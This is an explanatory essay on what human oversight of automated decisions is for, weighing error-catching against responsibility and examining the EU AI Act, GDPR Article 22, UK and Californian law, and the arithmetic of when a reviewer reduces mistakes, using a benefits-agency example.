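# What human oversight of automated decisions is for: catching errors, judging values, or carrying responsibility

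## What human oversight is and why its purpose is disputed

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people monitor a computer system that makes or largely determines decisions about other people, and can correct, override or stop it. Public bodies and companies use such systems to check benefit claims, grant credit, sort job applicants and support medical diagnosis. Some of these systems use machine learning to find patterns in past cases, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, includes both kinds in its 2025 briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

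Lawmakers often respond to worries about these systems by requiring a person somewhere in the process. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports more than forty US government policies with such a requirement. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (those with uses that the Act lists as able to seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights), and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely spell out what they want the person in the process to do, and scholars of oversight disagree about what that should be.

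### The benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency has a system that compares claims with tax records and flags those it classes as overpaid. An official must look at each flag before the agency stops a payment. Under the AI Act, the agency is the deployer because it uses the system, and the firm that built the software is the provider. The official is the reviewer, the person whose job is to check, approve or override an output, whatever their formal title. The system would probably count as high-risk, since the Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, quotes that entry.

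A claimant whose payment stops by mistake may fall behind on rent. Because the agency is a public body, it is also bound by the rule of law, the principle that those who hold power must follow known rules, give reasons and answer to independent courts. Its decisions also affect fundamental rights, such as dignity, equality and an effective remedy, which are guaranteed by constitutions, the EU Charter and human-rights treaties.

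The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already runs something similar. When people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, ask for an advance, a machine-learning model flags the requests that look risky and a caseworker reviews them, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The department's own record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, rates the model as around three times better at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected around 7,000 of the flagged requests over three years.

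*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the department is also testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and has promised that staff will make all the decisions. A few weeks before that report, the department said in a parliamentary answer, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That answer is compatible with using a model that only picks claims for a person to look at.

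### Two answers

The first answer, the safeguard view, treats the official as a technical safeguard whose post is justified only by the mistakes she removes. She sees only the cases the system flags, so she can catch wrongful stoppages but not overpayments that the system misses. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce risks sufficiently, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS also treats risk mitigation as the primary objective.

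On the second answer, the responsibility view, the official also makes a value judgement about what ought to happen and takes responsibility for it. Tax records may show that a claimant earned more than she declared, but they do not settle whether the agency should stop her whole payment this week when she has two children and misread a confusing form. Somebody has to decide that and be morally responsible for the decision, meaning that it is fitting to ask them for reasons and to praise or blame them. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes genuine moral responsibility as the reason for employing human oversight. Under a similar practical rule in *AllotNet*, the software may queue cases for people to review but may not reject anyone, because the final decision should stay with a human who can be asked to explain it.

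The two views overlap more than this suggests. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness among the overseer's tasks, so someone who holds the safeguard view can also let the official weigh hardship. The legal texts and the scholarship also differ. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, points out that scholars often tie oversight to human autonomy, the right of self-determination, whereas the Act names the prevention of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The disagreement between the two views becomes apparent when somebody proposes to do without the official.

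### May the agency remove the official?

If the agency buys a better system, and tests show that it errs less often than the official does, her post is in doubt on the safeguard view, though comparing error rates does not decide the matter by itself. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives a medical example in which a diagnostic system is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. At the same rates, 100 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong. If the official judged every flag afresh, she would cancel 80 of the wrong flags but also 180 of the 900 correct ones. The agency would end up with 200 mistakes instead of 100.

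She does much better if she picks her moments. If she cancels 50 of the wrong flags and only 20 of the correct ones, the total falls to 70. In general, let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong flags she cancels and *b* the share of correct flags she cancels. She reduces the number of mistakes when

*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*.

If one flag in ten is wrong, she must be more than nine times as likely to cancel a wrong flag as a correct one. If one in a hundred is wrong, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The official therefore has to be more discerning as the system improves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist whom the EDPS quotes, pointed out in 1983 that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The calculation above treats a wrongful stoppage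 and a missed overpayment as equally bad, so an agency that thinks a wrongful stoppage is much worse might still keep a mediocre reviewer for a while.

The case for involving an official is easier to make when the automated system is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, at first with no person involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the fully automated fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the reviewers added, and 44% is still a very high error rate. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

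On the responsibility view, a better error rate does not settle whether the official can be removed. Crootof and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately than a judge, which they call "an immense if", there might be reason to keep the judge for the sake of dignity and of giving reasons. But if the official makes decisions worse on balance, keeping her harms claimants through extra wrongful stoppages or missed overpayments, and anyone who defends her post has to explain why her judgement justifies those errors.

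An experiment by Faas and colleagues shows that the two aims can conflict. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. A simulated AI greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. The tenth situation always ended in a crash, so that everyone had a bad outcome to account for. Only participants left with a single option chose correctly more often. They also decided faster, but felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

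The participants were lay people with nothing real at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. The size of the effect could be quite different in a benefits office. But the design problem still applies there, because an agency that narrows an official's choices to make her more accurate may also remove the responsibility that, on the responsibility view, she is there to carry.

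Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to combine the two aims. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she has enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They also argue that the first three conditions suffice for moral responsibility, and they summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, we may hold responsible any official who can catch errors well, and both views would call for much the same working conditions. But their central objective is still to reduce risk, so their formula gives no reason to keep the official if a machine alone would reduce it further.

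### Gates and switches

Writers on oversight commonly distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop, but use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by cause and effect. A human in the loop has a constitutive role, called a gate, in which the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop has a corrective role, called a switch, in which the process produces decisions by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or override them.

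The official in the benefits agency is a gate, because no payment stops until she has dealt with the flag. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it becomes. If the agency changed its software so that payments stopped automatically after three days unless she objected, she would become a switch. Her screen might look almost the same, but flagged claimants would then lose their payments while she was off sick, instead of continuing to receive them.

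Baum and Laux separate three times at which a person on the loop can intervene:

- **During decisions.** The official watches flags come in and cancels a stoppage before it takes effect. A weekly review counts here too, as long as the agency holds the stoppages back until it is over.
- **After decisions.** A supervisor reads through last month's stoppages and has the threshold for a flag raised. This changes later decisions and leaves the earlier ones as they were.
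- **Before decisions.** The agency sets limits in advance, for instance that the system may not flag anyone who is in hospital, and revises them in the light of what happens. A limit that nobody can revisit is ordinary system design.

Only intervention during decisions can save individual claimants from having their benefits wrongly stopped. But people who set limits beforehand may still carry responsibility. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever sets the rules for an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out many steps on its own) must answer for what it does, even when not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. If the argument extends to benefits, the manager who chose the limits would have to answer to a claimant even if no official had ever opened the claimant's file.

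An official can be part of the decision chain without overseeing it. If she clicks "confirm" on every flag without judging it, she is a gate, but she is rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and intervene so as to reduce risks substantially. They define this role as corrective, so a gate must take on a second role to oversee, which is awkward but possible. A well-prepared switch may therefore protect claimants better than a perfunctory gate.

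Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows that having people in the process does not ensure effective oversight. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published a similar warning that EU law keeps putting people in the loop and risks providing only the appearance of oversight.

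The definition of an overseer leans towards the safeguard view because it includes reducing risk. Someone who holds the responsibility view could reply that requiring approval from an official who really judges each case is valuable in itself, whether or not it reduces risk.

### Nine roles

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for including a person and stress that one person may fill several roles at once. They use "human in the loop" for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, a broader use than Baum and Laux's. The table applies these roles to the benefits agency and sorts them by the view each serves.

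| Role | Example in the benefits agency | View it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | The official sees that the system has read a one-off back payment as monthly income, and cancels the flag | Safeguard, sometimes both |
| Resilience | A data feed breaks, flags multiply overnight, and a supervisor halts all stoppages | Safeguard |
| Justificatory | The official explains to the claimant why the payment stopped | Responsibility |
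| Dignitary | The official hears the claimant's own account before deciding | Mostly responsibility |
| Accountability | The official signs the decision and must defend it if the claimant appeals | Responsibility |
| Stand-in | After bad press the agency announces that "staff review every flag", and changes nothing else | Neither |
| Friction | Flags wait for a person, so the agency cannot stop ten thousand payments in a night | Mostly safeguard |
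| "Warm body" | A staffing agreement keeps the reviewers' jobs in place | Neither |
| Interface | A clerk types in the claimant's documents and reads out the result | Neither |

Correction is the hardest role to classify. Crootof and colleagues divide it into fixing factual errors, adapting a generally sound result to unusual circumstances, and countering bias. Fixing a misread payslip is purely a safeguard. But an official who cancels a statistically sound flag because it reflects a pattern that society regards as unjust is making a value judgement.

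In the strong version of the dignity argument, a human decision-maker shows respect for the claimant simply by being human. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more acceptable, the person matters because she can consider context or let the claimant contest the decision. The weaker version therefore relies mostly on the arguments for correction, justification and accountability.

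People also have reasons to present one role as another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are needed to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues object that this argument hides other remedies, such as demanding a more accurate system.

Each role requires different powers. To correct errors, the official must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, she must understand how the system reached it, but she may not need the power to change it. If the agency only wants someone to take the blame, which Crootof and colleagues describe as using a person as a "liability sponge", her presence may be enough.

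## What the laws say the human is there to do

Each role requires different powers, so the powers a law gives a reviewer are good evidence of what lawmakers want her to do. The EU's AI Act lists abilities she must have and ties them to reducing risk. The GDPR barely mentions her abilities. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, whether or not they are correct, for reasons that go back to the 1970s.

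### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports. The benefits agency's system would be one of these. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

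The amendment did not change the article's wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so part of the reviewer's job is to deal with problems the engineers could not fix.

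Paragraph 3 divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider must identify the oversight measures before selling the system. It can build them in where technically feasible, or leave the deployer to carry them out. The firm that supplies the benefits agency might build a screen that shows the tax record behind each flag, and instruct the agency to have a second official review any stoppage above a certain sum. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

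Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the reviewer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to the benefits agency.

| Ability | Example in the benefits agency | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The official knows that the system handles irregular earnings badly, and notices when flags double overnight | Catching errors |
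| Remain aware of automation bias | After fifty correct flags, she remembers that she will be inclined to accept the next one | Catching errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a risk score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of overpayment | Catching errors |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | She cancels a flag | Catching errors, or judging values |
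| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She halts all stoppages when a data feed breaks | Catching errors |

Only the power to override leaves much room for a value judgement. Paragraph 4 does not limit the grounds for using it, so the official could cancel a statistically sound flag because a family would go hungry, if benefits law gives her that discretion. But Article 14 does not require her to consider hardship, hear the claimant or explain the result.

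Article 14 also doesn't generally require her to approve anything. Paragraph 4 covers five abilities, and a switch, whose approval the agency doesn't need, can have all of them, just as a gate, whose approval it does need, can. The agency could therefore make her a switch and still comply with the article.

Paragraph 5 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, for instance software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only gate in the article. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* explains it by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law.)

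How much a second person helps depends on how "separately" the two people judge each match. Suppose each checker lets through 20 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 get past both, but if the same lookalikes fool both people, all 20 do. The rule also blocks more correct matches, because either checker can reject one. If each wrongly rejects 5 of every 100 correct matches, again independently, about 10 will fail to get two confirmations.

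All of this concerns whether the match is true, so paragraph 5 reflects the safeguard view almost exclusively. Under the recital, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate checks could suffice, with no written reasons. Lawmakers may drop the rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption removes the second check where a mistake may do the most harm.

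### What the deployer must do

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because an override button is of little use to an official whose manager reverses every override. The paragraph sets no figures, such as hours of training or minutes per case, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff.

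Article 26 also prohibits police who search recorded footage with biometric identification from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This ban applies however accurate the system is shown to be. Lawmakers took the wording from data protection law.

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The benefits agency would have to describe whom the system affects, what harm it might do them, and how it will implement human oversight according to the provider's instructions. It would then have to notify the authority that supervises the market. If the agency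 later halved the number of officials who review flags, it would have to update the assessment.

In this entry, the agency only has to describe its oversight. It does not have to show that its officials catch wrong flags, or even state which of the possible purposes they serve. But the same document must list the measures for when something goes wrong, including complaint mechanisms, so a careful agency at least has to consider who will answer claimants.

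Under Articles 14 and 26, the provider must make oversight possible and the deployer must staff it, but neither article places a duty on the official herself. On the responsibility view this is a large omission, because the person meant to be responsible for the decision has no obligations under the Act.

### Does reducing risk include respecting dignity?

Article 14(2) seems to settle the purpose of oversight in favour of the safeguard view. The aim is to reduce risk, and the Act as a whole resembles product safety law, in which a guard on a machine is there to prevent injuries, not to take responsibility for them.

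Someone who holds the responsibility view can reply that fundamental rights include dignity and an effective remedy, which a procedure may infringe even when the outcome is right. Suppose the system correctly finds that a claimant was overpaid, and the agency stops her money without anyone listening to her. If that infringes her rights, there is still a risk for oversight to reduce even if the system never makes a factual mistake.

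Recital 27 supports this reading to some extent. It recalls the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. According to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, the principle of human agency and oversight means that AI should be a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes a passage in which the guidelines base oversight on respect for human autonomy.

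Recital 27 has limited force, however. It calls the principles non-binding, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty that the article lacks. A good appeal can also respect someone's dignity without an official watching the system. So the recital makes it easier to count an undignified procedure as a risk, but it does not make the reviewer answerable for the decision.

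The Act goes further in one respect than the safeguard view would justify. A deployer must assign people to oversee a high-risk system even if it has excellent evidence that they make the results worse. Under the proportionality rule, the agency might give a very accurate system lighter oversight, but it must still provide some. The text does not show whether lawmakers assumed that a person reduces risk or wanted a person there regardless.

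*Better together*, by Ana Maria Corrêa, Sara Garsia and Abdullah Elbi, examines how well the Act serves three kinds of fairness: non-discrimination, accountability and empathy (the ability to understand another person's emotions and circumstances). They conclude that the Act only partly puts each into effect.

On accountability, they object that the Act gives tasks to people who are badly placed to perform them. The provider chooses the oversight measures, but the deployer knows the claimants, and the Act does not oblige the two to cooperate before the system goes into use. Article 14 also focuses on technical measures such as interfaces and does not explicitly mention organisational ones. The appointed overseer, whom they call the weakest link in the chain, may bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

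On empathy, they point out that an official needs time to look into someone's circumstances, and that the Act does not guarantee her that time. They add that explanations can backfire, because people tend to take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and then engage less with the case.

The complaint about time and organisation is fair to Article 14 but a little unfair to the Act as a whole. A regulator could well read "necessary support" in Article 26(2) to include enough time per case, and Article 26(1) requires organisational measures to ensure that the deployer follows the instructions for use. The same paper suggests that deployers test the oversight tasks first and tell staff how long to spend on them. Even read this way, the Act would leave room for empathy without requiring it.

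Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, reaches a related conclusion in a 2026 commentary on Article 14. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she groups the requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The Act is fairly specific about the first two. It lists the powers to override and stop the system, and what the overseer must understand. It includes little about the working environment beyond interface tools and "support", and nothing about workload or targets. Fink warns that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence.

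Fink also separates roles that concern the output, the process and accountability. She thinks people are not great at checking an algorithm's outputs for accuracy, but can provide the "ear" to which affected individuals are entitled. If she is right, Article 14 mainly equips the official to check outputs, which people do badly. It does not require the official to hear the claimant, though national administrative law may.

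### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it.

Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not list human intervention among them, although recital 71 does. A country could therefore pass a law that lets the benefits agency stop payments automatically, as long as the law protects claimants suitably.

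Whether the prohibition applies does not depend on the system's accuracy. A bank whose model predicts defaults better than any of its loan officers still needs one of the exceptions before it can refuse applicants automatically. It would need no exception, even with a much worse model, if a loan officer really took each decision. Recital 71 urges organisations to minimise errors, but doing so does not lift the prohibition.

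Such a rule is hard to explain on the safeguard view. If it were a rough precaution, based on the theory that decisions without people are usually worse, one would expect an exception for systems that are demonstrably better, and there has never been one.

### The fear of abdication

The rule comes from a law on data processing and liberties that the French parliament passed in January 1978, after a public outcry over a plan to link government files on citizens. Under Article 2, administrations and private bodies could not make a decision involving an appraisal of human behaviour on the sole basis of automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. For court decisions, the article omitted the word "sole", so on its face it barred judges from relying on such a profile at all.

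The French rule applied only where someone was judging how a person behaves. This is close to the value judgements that, on the responsibility view, only people should make.

The European Commission adopted almost the same formula in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. Its explanatory memorandum said the purpose was to protect a person's interest in participating in decisions that matter to her. According to the memorandum, if powerful institutions that held extensive profiles of people decided solely on the basis of someone's "data shadow", she would lose the capacity to influence their decisions. This concern could apply even if her data shadow were perfectly accurate.

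When the Commission amended the proposal in 1992, it feared that a computer's results would look "objective and incontrovertible" and that a human decision-maker might give them too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". Data processing could help with a decision, but human judgement also had to play a part. An employer, for example, should not reject a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. The Commission distinguished this from a cash machine refusing money to a customer over her credit limit, since the machine does not draw up a profile of her personality.

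The 1992 passage contains both views in part. Giving a result "too much weight" is a mistake about evidence, and the Commission was describing what psychologists now call automation bias. But abdication is a moral failing, because an employer who lets a test decide has given up a decision that was his to make, even if the choice turns out well.

The final directive, adopted in 1995, kept the rule as Article 15. The article covered decisions based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and dropped that restriction. Its Article 22 mentions profiling only as an example, so on the usual reading it also covers decisions that follow from fixed rules. Subject to exceptions, the GDPR requires a person wherever the consequences are serious enough,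 whereas the French law had required one for decisions that involved appraising behaviour.

The wording did not quite match the Commission's fear, because it covers decisions that a machine takes alone, not those where an official is present but defers to the machine. If the official approves every flag without review, the agency can argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated. Data protection regulators tried to close this gap in guidance that *Better together* quotes. Human involvement counts only if the person has "the authority and competence to change the decision", and a "token gesture" is not enough. An official who has both the authority and the competence but never uses them is still hard to classify.

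### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 has not changed so far, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a set of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also let an organisation use the contract exception even if a person could have taken the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

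The member states were also reluctant. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that their first draft deleted the rewrite altogether. A compromise in April restored part of it. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), this version kept the prohibition but clarified in a recital that, under the contract exception, an automated decision can be "necessary" even if automation is not the only way to take it.

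On a strict reading of "necessary", a bank with enough loan officers could rarely use the contract exception, because one of them could always decide instead. On the looser reading, the bank could automate its refusals, and applicants would deal with a person only if they asked for one.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027. Every line can still change until the institutions reach an agreement.

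### The UK and the Council of Europe

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. In most cases, organisations may make significant decisions by automated means alone. Article 22B keeps restrictions mainly for sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnic origin. A lender that uses only income and repayment history no longer needs one of the old exceptions to automate its decisions.

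In exchange, Article 22C requires the organisation to have safeguards that inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The human reviewer now comes in after the decision rather than before it, and only when someone asks. Her job is to listen and reconsider, which serves the claimant's interest in being heard more than it helps catch errors. A claimant who does not realise that a decision is wrong, or is too ill to complain, gets no human check.

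Article 22A also puts the regulators' idea into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who assesses this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Those regulations could make the test clearer, or they could allow a government to declare a fairly minimal check sufficient.

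British benefits law had separated the decision from the responsibility long before. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions on the minister's behalf if an officer is responsible for its operation. The officer does not have to see the claimant's file. The DWP's promise that staff will make all the decisions in its new claim reviews therefore goes beyond what that section requires.

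The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds states, which must regulate others. Under Article 8, states must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that fit the context and the risks, but the explanatory report describes oversight broadly enough to include audits and supervisory bodies. One separate article covers dignity and autonomy, and another covers accountability and responsibility. A state can therefore make somebody accountable without putting a reviewer in each office.

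Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees for anyone whose human rights are significantly affected by an AI system. The explanatory report gives human oversight as an example, including review before or after the decision. It also repeats the AI Act's language about competence, training and authority. But the reviewer's purpose is different here, because human review, like the means to contest the decision, is part of a fair procedure for the affected person.

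### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is more specific about what the reviewer must do. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). If they rely "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with information such as managers' evaluations, the worker's own work or interviews with witnesses. The employer has to disregard the output if the reviewer finds nothing to support it, or thinks that it is wrong, leaves something out or is misleading.

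These are all grounds for doubting the output, so the duty to corroborate fits the safeguard view. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner was idle for two hours, and the reviewer learns that the scanner was broken. She can reject the recommendation as misleading. If the worker really was idle, but dismissal seems harsh after ten good years, this duty gives her no clear reason to block the dismissal. The ban on sole reliance is closer to Article 22, since it applies to accurate systems too.

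The word "primarily" deals with the problem the Commission's drafters left open. An employer cannot escape the law just by adding a supervisor to sign off on decisions, because a decision that rests mainly on the machine's output still needs corroboration. People will no doubt dispute how much reliance counts as "primary".

The law gives workers less than its title suggests. The employer must tell them afterwards that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and they can ask for a description of the data. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have required advance notice. Workers cannot sue under the new law, and public authorities can impose penalties of at most 500 dollars per violation.

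SmarterArticles also doubts that the check will be independent, because the reviewer may be checking a machine's conclusion against numbers the same machine produced. Witness interviews would avoid this problem, but a personnel file might not if it mostly contains last year's scores from the same system.

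## Catching the system's errors

A reviewer who checks a machine's conclusion against the same machine's numbers will find few of its mistakes. Better evidence helps, but even a careful reviewer sometimes changes an output that was right. If review is meant as a safeguard against errors, the agency needs to know how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many she introduces.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

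The rule for the benefits official holds for any reviewer whose cases have only two possible outcomes, such as stopping a payment or continuing it, as long as all mistakes are equally bad. With *e* again as the system's error rate, *d* as the share of wrong outputs she corrects and *f* as the share of right outputs she wrongly changes (earlier *a* and *b*), she reduces the total only if

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

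Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of a system's wrong outputs and spoils 2% of its right ones. If the system errs in 5% of 10,000 cases, it makes 500 mistakes. She corrects 200 of them and adds 190, which leaves 490. If the agency then buys a system that errs in only 1% of cases, she corrects 40 mistakes and adds 198, which raises the total from 100 to 258. She breaks even when the system's error rate is *e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*), where *d* is the share of wrong outputs she corrects and *f* is the share of right outputs she spoils. Here, that rate is about 4.8%. Below it, the agency makes fewer mistakes without her.

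The agency might not think all mistakes are equally bad. If the system flags overpayments, the official with the 1% system prevents 40 wrongful stoppages but lets 198 real overpayments through. The agency should keep her only if it thinks a wrongful stoppage is at least five times as bad as a missed overpayment, which is a reasonable view.

It could also send her fewer cases. Suppose the 1% system can pick out the 1,000 outputs it is least certain about, and these contain 60 of its 100 mistakes. If the official reviews only those, she corrects 24 mistakes and adds about 19, so the total falls to about 95. But she never sees the other 40 mistakes, where the system was confident. She may also correct less than 40% of the mistakes she sees, because cases that are hard for the system may be hard for her too.

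When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, noticing a mistake is not enough to correct it. An official who has to work out how much someone was overpaid may realise that the system's figure is wrong and replace it with another wrong figure.

The inequality also treats each case separately, so it can undervalue a reviewer. If she notices that the system keeps counting one-off back payments as monthly income, and the provider fixes the rule, she prevents mistakes in cases she never reviews. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, people who monitor individual outputs report problems to others who can retrain or redesign the system.

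### Discernment and caution

The example keeps *d* and *f* fixed while the system improves, but a sensible reviewer would become more cautious about overruling a system that is nearly always right. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this with signal detection theory, a model of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error on given evidence).

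If the official cancels a flag whenever her doubts about it pass a threshold, lowering that threshold makes her cancel more wrong flags and also more right ones, so *d* and *f* rise together. To raise *d* without raising *f*, she has to become more sensitive, meaning better at telling wrong flags from right ones. Benk (2026) applies the same distinction to analysts who confirm suspects, and warns that a low threshold for confirming increases the risk of false accusations even if accuracy remains high.

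We can use the standard version of the model to calculate how well the reviewer would do if her sensitivity stayed the same but she used the threshold that minimises mistakes.

| Mistakes in 10,000 cases | System errs in 5% | System errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 500 | 100 |
| Reviewer corrects 40% of wrong outputs, spoils 2% of right ones | 490 | 258 |
| Equally sensitive reviewer with the best threshold | about 438 | about 98 |

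Caution makes her considerably more useful with the 5% system, but with the 1% system it only keeps her from doing more harm than good. She corrects about 5 of the 100 mistakes, adds about 3, and approves everything else. An observer might accuse her of rubber-stamping, although she is doing the best she can with the sensitivity she has.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues set out conditions under which people can detect errors and act on them. The reviewer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must also be able to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. To meet these conditions, the benefits official mostly needs time, independent information, skill and authority.

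An official with 100 flags to clear in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. That may be enough time to spot a wrong name, but not to ring an employer and ask whether a payment was a one-off. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting the system's outputs quickly.

**Independent information.** If the official sees only the tax record that triggered the flag, she may well misread it as the system did. She needs something the system lacked, such as a payslip or the claimant's own account. Some failures are obvious, such as when a broken data feed doubles the number of flags overnight, but a flag caused by a misread back payment looks like any other. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, calls the second kind a silent failure. Participants in its preliminary study most readily described checking less when they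 programmed with AI, because coding agents can deliver a complete program that runs.

To catch the system's errors, the official has to know benefits law and how the system tends to behave. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites Bainbridge's 1983 paper for the point that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also lists loss of skill among the possible effects of automation when people make the final decision. Someone who has confirmed flags for five years may no longer be able to work out an entitlement from scratch. This is plausible, but a 1983 paper can't establish how quickly it would happen in a modern benefits office.

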